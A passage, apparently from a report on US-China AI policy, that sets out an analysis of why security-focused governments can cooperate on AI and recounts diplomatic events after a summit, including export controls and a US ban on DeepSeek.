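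Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest why such cooperation is possible between governments that treat AI as a security issue. A measure a country takes to protect itself can also protect others that face the same danger. If the United States made its labs guard their models' weights against Chinese spies, criminals would also find the weights harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite biological weapons as a precedent, since states first ended their own programs for national reasons and later negotiated a treaty. They expect the opposite when governments mainly want to win a race, since each then has a reason to take less care and to distrust any agreement.

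Both patterns appeared in the weeks after the summit. On 16 October China proposed its export controls, which would also make it harder for foreign criminals to get Chinese hacking tools. On 19 October the United States made its ban on DeepSeek public. China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the ban and threatened to take "all necessary measures" if China suffered substantive harm. In the same statement, it asked both sides to use the new AI dialogue to manage their differences. The American rule on data centers still took effect a month later.
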